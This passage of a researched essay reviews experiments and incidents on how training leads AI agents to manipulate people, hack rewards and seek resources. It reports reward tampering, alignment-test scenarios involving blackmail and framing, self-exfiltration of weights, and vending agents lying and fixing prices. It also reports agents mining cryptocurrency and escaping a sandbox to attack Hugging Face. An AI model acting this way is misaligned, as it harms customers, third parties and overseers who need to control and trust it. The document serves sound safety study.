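| All ethical violations | 108 | 106 | 90 | 82 |
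| Share of available points | 35.2% | 33.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% |

The trained agent manipulated other characters 20% more often than an agent playing at random and exercised more of all four kinds of power, but it didn't deceive more often. A score assigned by a program can therefore reward manipulation when a game's characters control what the agent needs, though the increase was moderate.

The kind of harm also depended on the game. A program awarded the points in all four games compared, but agents trained on those points developed noticeably different mixtures of deception, killing, stealing and power-seeking in each. Pan concludes that the harms are hard to predict without knowing the environment.

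Two features of the benchmark probably make these effects look larger than they would be in an average game. The researchers chose the 30 test games because agents that scored well in them also tended to do more harm. They also counted harms per playthrough, so an agent that stays in the story longer has more chances to cause them. Even so, achievements compatible with moral behaviour accounted for 76.7% of the points on offer and about 80% of those the trained agent earned.

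Pan tried two remedies. For the trained agent, a separate model estimated the harm in each available action, and the researchers subtracted a penalty from the value the agent assigned to any action whose estimated harm passed a threshold. The penalty slightly lowered total violations, but deception rose from 100 to 108. Telling GPT-4 to behave ethically lowered its violations from 90 to 82 and reduced its score by about a tenth. Most of the lost points came from immoral achievements, as intended.

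The games also differ from chat training because the agent chooses among lies that a human author wrote, whereas a chat model has to compose its own. The characters follow a script, so they can become suspicious only in ways the author planned. MACHIAVELLI is therefore better evidence about which strategies a program's score can reward than about how well a language model would learn to manipulate real people.

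### A business scored by its bank balance

In more recent tests, language models run a simulated business and try to make money. *Vending-Bench* (2025) put a model in charge of a vending machine, with email, web search and a helper that restocks the machine. The original paper mostly documented incompetence. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model wrongly thought its stock had arrived, sent emergency messages to executives and then declared the business closed.

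Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later released a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it covers a full simulated year, includes adversarial suppliers, and uses the average of five runs as its main score. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can contact one another.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It did so partly by lying to suppliers. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about the model, Claude won a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it had also bought from their competitors. It also made up lower quotes from other companies.

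Later models used similar tactics. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper distributor that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 invented competing quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Customers lost money too. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 listed not paying refunds as a successful strategy and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars. Opus 5 paid its Arena customers only $8.54. Paying a refund reduces the bank balance, so refusing one raises the score unless the simulation later penalizes the refusal.

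The models also tried to control their competitors. Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing agreement with the three other models in its Arena. In a 2026 match described by TechCrunch (quoted in Reece, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing might break US competition law but later proposed similar arrangements. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the GPT model broke two, and Kimi broke one.

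Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This is the clearest attempt at power-seeking in these reports, because the control would have outlasted any single sale. Breaking a truce, by contrast, wins sales for a while but doesn't give the model much control over anyone. In separate business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

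Social influence works through people, so a plan to control another AI model is only an analogue of it. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarizing a news report, the Arena agents knew their competitors were AI systems. A model might behave differently toward a human shopkeeper. The lies to suppliers and the unpaid refunds are closer to social influence on humans, although the other parties were simulated there too.

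Other models made money with less misconduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 kept only one of the deceptive and power-seeking practices seen in earlier Claude models, price-fixing, and used it less often. It also earned less. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in publicizing this result, but he was citing Andon Labs' own test. If the account is right, a model can win at running a business scored on profit without being dishonest.

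### An evaluation is not a training run

Vending-Bench belongs in the bottom-left cell of the table only as a test, because its score doesn't update the model. The model therefore can't have learned to lie to suppliers from the simulation. The models start with whatever they learned in their developers' training, and the reports don't specify how much of that training used human ratings, automatic scores or business tasks.

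The misconduct has at least three possible explanations. A model might have learned during reinforcement learning that bending rules increases reward, it might be imitating ruthless businesspeople from the text it first learned from, or it might be taking an instruction to make money too literally. The drop in misconduct from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 suggests that something in how Anthropic built the models affects it, but doesn't show which part. Hubinger was concerned about what a model would learn if developers trained it on tasks like Vending-Bench, and an evaluation can't test that.

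Pan also found that a model can drift into harmful conduct during a long task, even without training. In one experiment, GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote its own tweets to make them more engaging. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, even under instructions to avoid toxicity. In another, an agent with simulated banking tools followed all the user's conditions until it encountered two errors, then attempted an unauthorized payment. A year-long business simulation gives a model thousands of opportunities for this kind of drift, which short tests would miss.

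### Where people stand in the path to the score

The MACHIAVELLI and programming results both count against the simplest form of specialization, in which only human graders teach a model to mislead or manipulate people. In the games, a program gave the agent points for manipulating characters who controlled what it needed. In the programming task, no people were involved in training, but the tests missed the same kinds of errors that people miss, and the model's work misled human reviewers.

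Whether a model practises influencing people therefore seems to depend at least as much on the task's subject and the actions available to the model as on the type of grader. This agrees with Shah's view of marketing systems, and with Shen's experiments, in which models learned different misconduct from the API task than from the validation task.

But the grader may still matter. Pan didn't train a second agent on the same games with human ratings, and those ratings might have produced far more deception than the points did. Flattery has little use in a game that awards points for achievements, unless a character responds to it. Wen and colleagues' programming model had no opportunity to take computing power or credentials, so its training can't show whether human approval would encourage or discourage taking them.

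### Filling all four cells

A full experiment would train four copies of one model, each with a different combination of task and grader. Two copies would negotiate prices, and two would speed up programs. Within each pair, people would rate one copy's results, while a program would score the other's from the final price or the running time. All four would have the same tools, including messages and a terminal, and the same number of steps per task. Researchers would then test every copy, along with an untrained one, in the situations with the café owner and the sixteen processors.

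Suppose, to use invented figures, that the copies commit the following numbers of manipulative acts per thousand tests.

| Grader in training | Trained to negotiate | Trained to speed up programs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 3 |
| A program | 8 | 2 |

The usual contrast, between the 9 and the 2, gives a difference of 7. In the full table, changing the grader accounts for 1 of this and changing the subject for 6, but a reader who saw only the usual contrast might attribute all 7 to the grader. The proportions could be quite different for unauthorized use of processors. The grader's effect may also depend on the subject, much as Shah guessed in his debate with Garrabrant. For example, human ratings might raise manipulation by 5 among negotiators but not at all among coding agents.

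The graders would also have to be about equally easy to fool. Both versions of Wen and colleagues' programming reward were programs, but they had very different effects. If the human raters approved 40% of bad work and the program approved 2%, the experiment would mostly measure that gap. Researchers could estimate the gap beforehand by giving each grader the same deliberately bad attempts, then adjust the tests or the raters' time until the approval rates matched. They would also need several training runs in each cell, because a single run can go wrong by chance.

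The studies by Wen and colleagues, Pan, and Andon Labs each cover only part of this design. Their models, tools and measures differ too much to combine the results into one table. Even the two tasks in Wen and colleagues' study used different starting models.

A smaller experiment could test the combination with the least direct evidence, a technical task graded by people. Researchers could repeat Shen's API task, in which the agent exceeded a cap on outside requests, but have people rate the finished jobs without seeing how many requests the agent made. If a copy of the model trained on these ratings exceeded the cap about as often as a copy trained on the program's score, something other than the automatic grader would be causing the model to take extra resources.

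## Experiments on whether one kind of misconduct spreads to the other

Misconduct that a model learns from code can spread to conversation. In some experiments, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also deceived users or tried to frame a colleague. In others, models cheated on code just as readily but behaved normally elsewhere. There is much less evidence on whether misconduct spreads in the opposite direction, from flattery to tampering. Shen's models carried habits between reporting and resource tasks, but both kinds of task were technical.

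How far these results apply to the training mix depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates a fixed set of answers written by people or other models, so it can learn misconduct that it would never have tried by itself. Reinforcement learning could not have rewarded that misconduct, because it rewards only what the model tries. The proposal to replace conversational tasks with technical ones concerns reinforcement learning, but much of the evidence that misconduct spreads comes from fine-tuning.

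### From flattery to a reward script

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether sycophancy can lead to tampering. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), they used reinforcement learning to train a Claude model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. The series began by rewarding the model for political sycophancy, or matching a user's views. Later tasks rewarded it for altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete.

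The researchers then put the model in a situation it hadn't encountered in training. A user asked how many training episodes it had completed. The model could open a folder containing a script that seemed to calculate its reward and another that checked whether anyone had changed the first.

In one run, the model deleted the checking script, wrote that the script had been "blocking me from hacking the reward function", and set its reward to a million. It then told the user that it had completed a million episodes. But the model both rewrote its reward and evaded detection in fewer than one run in a thousand.

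Critics who read the transcripts objected that the study counted every edit to the reward script as tampering. In one case, the model changed the reward from −10 to −9 to "show we are learning", and told the user so. In another, it seemed to think that a negative reward would discourage it from communicating, and tried to fix this. One critic judged two of seven cases fully malign, one partly malign, three partly benign, and one neither. Seven cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that the published counts included many edits the model made out of confusion.

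One of the researchers replied that editing the script was objectionable whatever the motive, because the user had only asked for a number. But he agreed that the paper should have explained that some of the edits looked benign. He also accepted that the setting was unrealistic. The script returned −10 regardless of what the model did, so it couldn't have been a working reward function.

Even if the true rate was only a quarter of the published one, the model sometimes did something more serious than anything it had practised. The result for the full series doesn't isolate the effect of sycophancy, because the model had also been rewarded for altering a checklist. The result shows that small acts of cheating can lead to larger ones, but it is weak evidence that a model trained only to flatter people would start editing files.

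### Fine-tuning on bad code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, tested whether misconduct in code spreads to conversation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any comment or warning.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For instance, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave violent or illegal advice. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

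Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show similar misconduct, so coding practice alone wasn't the cause. The misconduct also didn't appear in models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intention the code implies. Supplying a security flaw the user requested doesn't betray the user the way secretly planting one does.

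Models gave misaligned answers more often when the questions resembled the training examples. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions. A developer whose test questions look too little like code could therefore wrongly conclude that the misconduct had stayed in the coding domain.

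Besides making offensive statements, the models trained on insecure code were more likely to deceive, and their results on MACHIAVELLI, the collection of text games that Pan describes, differed markedly from those of the comparison models. But Betley and colleagues describe the misconduct as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that says AI should rule the world, for example, has not tried to gain control of anything.

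### Fine-tuning on harmless cheating

Developers are more likely to reward a shortcut by mistake than to train a model on secretly insecure code, so in *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of harmless shortcuts. Their 1,073 short dialogues cover 35 kinds of task, including writing functions, emails and poems. In each, the user explains how they will grade the answer, and the assistant exploits that method. For example, if the user will check an email for polite phrases, the assistant can fill it with them and neglect the message. The researchers removed dialogues in which the assistant lied or gave dangerous advice.

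After this training, GPT-4.1 preferred graders who were likely to overlook poor work. When asked to write its own reward function, it tended to write one that always gave the maximum reward. It also tried to cheat by altering the game's software in 94% of the chess games it played through a computer terminal. When the researchers explicitly told it to cheat, it succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 27% before fine-tuning.

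The chess result is perhaps better evidence than the reward script experiment that misconduct can spread to technical tampering. The training examples were single replies, many to writing tasks, yet the model tried to alter software over several steps. But some of the examples involved code, so this isn't a clean test either.

GPT-4.1 also gave some broadly misaligned answers, though fewer than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice. It wrote fantasies about dictatorship and, when told its developers would delete it, sometimes tried to copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Trying to keep running against the developers' wishes is closer to power-seeking than expressing an offensive opinion is.

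This broader misconduct appeared when Taylor and colleagues trained the model on a variety of tasks, but not when they trained it only on the coding examples. They take this as some evidence that reinforcement learning on code with automatic checks may avoid broad misalignment, although they tested only fine-tuning. The misconduct persisted when they mixed the cheating dialogues with many honest ones, so adding ordinary tasks to a training set may not prevent it from spreading.

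### One character in many settings

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for a mechanism inside the models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad examples led to misaligned answers on other subjects. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

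Wang and colleagues then compared the models before and after training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

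One proposed explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate an unpleasant character who would give such advice. That character also does other unpleasant things, so the misconduct spreads to subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover. If this is right, two kinds of misconduct are linked whenever the model associates both with the same character, even if they require different skills.

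Even when misconduct spreads beyond the training domain, its form can still depend on the original task. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned wanting control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers produced the code examples differently from the advice.

Good behaviour also spread. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on bad code and trained it on 140 correct answers about health. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.5%. Training on secure code worked about as well. These results concern one easily reversed kind of misalignment, and the researchers warn against assuming that a little extra training would fix other kinds.

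*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) gave models math problems that they could either solve or pass by altering the testing software. When as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained such a hack, the models learned it, and it resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. A developer who fine-tunes a model on another model's answers could therefore import cheating, even if only a few of those answers contain it.

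### When a model learns to cheat by itself

Wang and colleagues also studied whether misconduct learned in ordinary reinforcement learning spreads. They trained two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family on the same programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that missed changes to the tests, and it learned to cheat about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and cheated close to 0% of the time. Comparing the two separates the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of practising code.

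Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test. But the copy that cheated more was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks when they conflicted with another objective, such as making a system faster. Both tendencies increased during its training, while they decreased in the copy with the strict grader. The cheating copy didn't invent more facts about events after its training data ended.

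This counts against containment, because training on code affected how honestly the model answered users. The change is modest, and it resembles apparent-success-seeking more than a wish to harm anyone. The score of 0% is little evidence about power-seeking, because the test counted malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts as misalignment, but not a mere wish for more power.

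MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also cooperated with malicious people and tried to subvert oversight. Several groups have tried to reproduce this result elsewhere. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced it in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available chat model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a model had to cheat to pass. The instructions hinted that the model could either end the program before the tests ran or recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers.

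Jose and Stastny repeated the training five times and gave each trained model ten measures of misconduct. Eight came from conversations in which an AI auditor tried to provoke deception or other bad behaviour. The remaining two measures used staged workplace situations:

- In Frame Colleague, the model assists a trading firm. It learns that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has the opportunity to fabricate a violation.
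- In Monitor Disruption, the model learns that a new system will soon be able to detect misaligned AI. It also has information that it could use to blackmail someone into stopping the project.

Models that learned to cheat during training became worse on most of the measures, but there was no similar change in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

The workplace situations directly test whether a model will use social influence to gain or keep power, for example by framing a manager to expand its own role or blackmailing someone to avoid monitoring. The models in these experiments had learned only to exploit software tests. If similar effects occur in commercial systems, technical training could lead to more social influence as well as more tampering.

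### When cheating stays in code

The UK government's AI Security Institute got less consistent results. Its researchers trained four openly available models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, on programming problems with three possible hacks. The models generally learned to cheat when their instructions described the hacks, even though the instructions also prohibited them. The effects on other behaviour varied between models and between runs of the same model.

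Two training runs of the smaller Olmo model differed only in their random starting point, but one resulting model framed the colleague 65% of the time and the other 39%. The first model averaged only 12.8% across all six of the institute's misalignment tests because it rarely misbehaved on the others. A developer could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which test it ran.

The institute's researchers also found that their original AI judges had counted gibberish, confusion and academic discussion as misconduct, so they switched to a stricter one. Similar errors could inflate other results, especially for smaller models, whose answers often drift from the question.

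Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov found even less spread in 2026. They trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a large collection of coding environments with many possible hacks. They didn't tell the models about the hacks, but both discovered some and learned to use them. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before using one. In one environment, it replaced the program that carried out its commands with a dummy that always reported success.

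The models also cheated more in settings they hadn't trained on. One of these tested whether a model would take more processors than it was allowed, to speed up a calculation. Cheating in this setting rose steadily as training on the other tasks continued. Not all of it involved taking processors, because the model also did long calculations before the timer started and reused the answers. The result therefore shows that cheating spread to a task where resource acquisition was possible, but not how much of the increase was resource acquisition.

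Both trained models scored close to zero on six broader tests taken from the Anthropic study, except on Monitor Disruption, where Kimi sometimes misbehaved both before and after training. Conversations with an automated auditor also showed little or no change.

Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke wider misconduct. Partway through training, they added instructions warning that cheating was completely unacceptable and a clear sign of a misaligned model. Cheating fell briefly, then returned as the model learned to ignore the warning, but the model's broader behaviour still didn't change.

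The researchers think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to get reward. In an unfamiliar setting, a model would often try the first exploit it thought of and then stop, even though a little more searching would have turned up one that worked. The researchers admit that longer or better training might have produced a stronger tendency to seek reward. They had trouble training Kimi, and they discarded the end of GPT-OSS's run because the model had begun producing random text.

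Some researchers also say that unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment by rewarding cheating have failed. If so, published results make this effect look more common than it is, but outsiders cannot check how well those attempts were designed.

OpenAI's March 2026 note on "metagaming" reports another negative result. Metagaming means reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the task doesn't mention this. The researchers examined o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, during reinforcement learning before its safety training. Metagaming became more common in both engineering and alignment tests, but the researchers saw no sign of a villainous character in the model's reasoning and no misaligned answers on two sets of questions from the Anthropic study.

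This is weak evidence that cheating stays contained, because the model rarely succeeded at cheating in that part of its training. The model also misbehaved without showing a villainous character. In a scenario that strongly pushed it to falsify records, it misbehaved in 95.2% of samples late in this stage, compared with 0.7% for the released version. Attention to the grader spread most clearly, and it could later support honest or dishonest behaviour.

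### Why the results conflict

The main reinforcement learning experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Model | How the model learned of the hacks | Effect on other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | o3-mini family | Discovered them in training | More deception about tools and more sabotage of oversight |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints in its instructions | Broadly worse |
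| UK AI Security Institute | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Instructions, implanted documents, or both | Worse in some models and runs |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Discovered them in training | Almost none |

One proposed explanation is that the spread of misconduct depends on implanted knowledge. In some experiments, researchers first train a model on thousands of artificial articles and reports about reward hacking. These documents might teach the model to associate hacking with other bad behaviour, whereas a model that discovers the same tricks by itself might learn them only as ways to pass a test.

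Jose and Stastny's experiments support part of this. They gave Llama about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. The model then described hacking more favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that were not given the documents. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and bad behaviour instead of replacing it.

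Another set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. After training on these documents and learning to hack, the model gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. What a model associates with cheating can therefore determine how its other behavior changes when it learns to cheat.

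Misconduct can also spread without implanted documents. Llama became broadly misaligned with only hints in its instructions, although those hints may have had the same effect as documents by naming the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' model learned to cheat without such documents and then became more deceptive.

The spread of misconduct may also depend on whether the model treats cheating as forbidden. Jose and Stastny told some copies of Llama that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These copies still learned to hack, but their broader misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code caused little broader misalignment when the user had asked for such code. The UK institute found no clear benefit from similar instructions, but tested them only on a 7-billion-parameter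 model. Permission may prevent spread in some models but not in others.

More varied training tasks could either increase or reduce the spread of misconduct. Taylor and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when their examples went beyond code. The UK institute's researchers used only three hacks and suspected that more variety would force a model to learn a general habit of looking for exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov used many more hacks and saw less spread. They suggest that learning many separate tricks may not push a model to adopt a single identity as a cheat.

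These results may be compatible, because training on varied subjects differs from training on varied hacks. A model that cheats on poems, emails and code could learn that it cheats in general, while a model that cheats on code in twenty ways could learn only that it cheats on code. Nobody has varied the two separately while keeping the model and the amount of training fixed. Yudelson and Ivanov also doubt that their environments were more diverse than Anthropic's, where misconduct did spread.

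In Wang and colleagues' experiments, earlier safety training made more difference in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on bad advice, one with safety training and one without, and both became highly misaligned. They then trained two versions of o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using an AI grader to reward bad advice and insecure code, and the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour has more influence when the model learns from its own attempts, which is similar to what Eshuijs and colleagues argued in their work on simulated users.

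Safety training might therefore explain some of the negative results. According to Moonshot's technical report, Kimi's reinforcement learning also used reward models to judge qualities such as helpfulness. Commentators have suggested that such training could weaken the link between cheating and malice before anyone tries to exploit it. But Llama 3.3 70B was also a finished chat model and still became broadly misaligned, so earlier training of this kind doesn't always prevent misconduct from spreading.

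The choice of model may explain more. *Investigating reward hacking*, a project by the open research group EleutherAI, fine-tuned models on one set of coding exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models cheated more on the new exploits only when explicitly asked to, while GPT-OSS models did so with or without being asked. The same training can therefore make one family of models more likely to cheat unprompted and mainly make another better at cheating when asked.

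GPT-OSS 120b provides the closest comparison between the conflicting studies. The UK institute found that the model's broader misconduct increased little after it learned to cheat from hints, and that its misalignment score fell when hints were combined with implanted documents. Yudelson and Ivanov used different environments and no hints, and saw almost no change in the same model. But when they fine-tuned it on insecure code, it did become broadly misaligned. Misconduct can evidently spread beyond code in this model, but learning to cheat through reinforcement learning didn't reliably cause it to spread.

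## What chat systems and technical agents have done in practice

In the best-documented incidents so far, a chatbot flattered its users and technical agents took computing power and access, much as specialization predicts. But in July 2026 a technical agent invented several people and used them to pressure a real programmer. These incidents involved real users, real companies and developers' own training runs, whereas most of the experiments used simulations. However, they are weaker evidence of the causes of the behavior than of the behavior itself, because they lack a comparison copy of the model with different training.

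### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, early use and user feedback had convinced the company that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI changed several things in the update, so it doesn't cleanly show that training on approval produces flattery. The company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, but it also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding it in check. The company thought user ratings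 had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the problem simply on too much attention to short-term feedback.

A small change in the weight of a reward signal can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main signal gives 0.9 to an honest reply to the café owner and 0.7 to a flattering one, while the signal from user ratings gives 0.3 to the honest reply and 0.9 to the flattering one. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

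honest reply: 0.9 − 0.6w

flattering reply: 0.7 + 0.2w.

The flattering reply earns more once w exceeds 0.25. Below that, the same user ratings do no visible harm.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had reacted well. OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up ratings among other measures. A model that has learned to win such ratings should do well in these trials, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy.

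The case supports the first half of specialization, but only for sycophancy. OpenAI did not report that the model tried to get money, access or lasting influence over anyone. The case also suggests that how much a model flatters users depends on how its developer combines reward signals, so two models with equal amounts of conversational training could differ greatly.

### Mining cryptocurrency during training

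ROME, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, misbehaved during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), its technical report, describes programming tasks that each included written instructions, a fixed software environment and tests to check the result. The developers also had an AI auditor look for tests that a wrong solution could pass. ROME's training is close to a pure example of automatically graded technical training.

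A firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers that were training an AI agent. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs. When they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They saw in the logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

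The agent probed Alibaba's internal network and opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. It also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors intended for training. No one had prompted it to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it. This is a clear case of technical resource acquisition. It is more serious than taking a third processor for ten minutes, because an outside connection can weaken the developers' control over their own machines.

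Yet the mining doesn't fit neatly with the theory it seems to support. Unlike the extra requests in Shen's API task, mining doesn't help an agent score better, and it uses up processors, so there is no obvious reason why the grader would have favoured attempts that included it. Training could still have reinforced mining by accident if some of those attempts passed.

The developers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning, but they don't identify a goal that the currency would have served. Another explanation, also speculative, is that the agent might have been repeating something from its earlier training, which drew on about a million code repositories, terminal sessions from developers' forums and records of other models at work.

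To help show whether reinforcement learning led ROME to mine cryptocurrency, the developers could take the version from just before that training and give it the same tasks and tools. If that version mined as often, reinforcement learning was not the source. If mining appeared only later and became more common as training continued, reinforcement learning probably contributed. The developers would still need to test a copy trained on conversation to find out whether the technical tasks were responsible.

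### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident also began in training, on an office task. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, a newsletter article from August 2026, describes a presentation by two OpenAI researchers. On 8 May, a model was working on a spreadsheet that linked to online files, but its sandbox blocked it from opening them. The model probed the sandbox and found a way to leave messages that other agents could read. On 26 May, one agent found a way onto the internet and told the others. OpenAI's staff noticed nothing until early July, when the agents' activity crashed an internal server.

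OpenAI reset the server, then started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security benchmark. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to get a secret code. In an estimated 30–40% of the programs, that flaw can't be used to get the code, which made the task impossible for many agents.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Cotra also wrote the scenario about Alex. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models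 and datasets, and gained access to private databases and code.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly because of a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would grade them. They had already worked out how to produce the secret codes without using the specified flaw. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would examine the record of their work and reject codes obtained this way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the codes. Instead, they spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer they expected, and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's data.

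The investigators used an AI system to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
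| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand or reach the scorer in about 60 of the 100 cases, and to find solutions or records in about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

On this account, the agents took control of another company's computers to tamper with their own grading. This fits the technical half of specialization well. Two-thirds of the agents also showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, which would be useful for more than one task. The agents pursued any step they believed lay between their actions and their score, even where no such step existed, which is roughly what one would expect from Everitt and colleagues' diagrams.

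Most of the deception, too, was aimed at software. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records contained falsified results, all of them small tests. In the cases the investigators examined, the agents' written reasoning about altering records was always about the automated scorer. The agents often reasoned about avoiding automatic security checks but rarely about hiding from people.

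Hundreds of agents joined the break-in, but one exchange suggests that they were more cautious about manipulating people than about breaking into machines. An agent gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset for permission to use the data. It asked the other agents first, and one of them vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. The first agent then dropped the plan.

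If the agents generally made this distinction, earlier training might have taught them a rule about people that didn't extend to computers. But this is a single case, and some agents did mislead people in smaller ways, such as by giving malicious files harmless descriptions. Agents also pressured one another. They recruited agents with little time left to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks, and urged reluctant ones to keep their promises. As with the vending-machine agents, pressure on another AI system is only an analogue of social influence.

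The relevant training may not all have been about reward for technical results. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why so many joined a project that other agents had started, but the investigators did not examine it. The agreed scope of their work did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

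There were also so many records that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. They found that it made mistakes and often took the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The account of the agents' motives depends partly on the model's judgement, though the basic facts of the attack do not.

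### Fake people in a security test

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded a much clearer case of a technical agent using social influence. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security exercises on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet.

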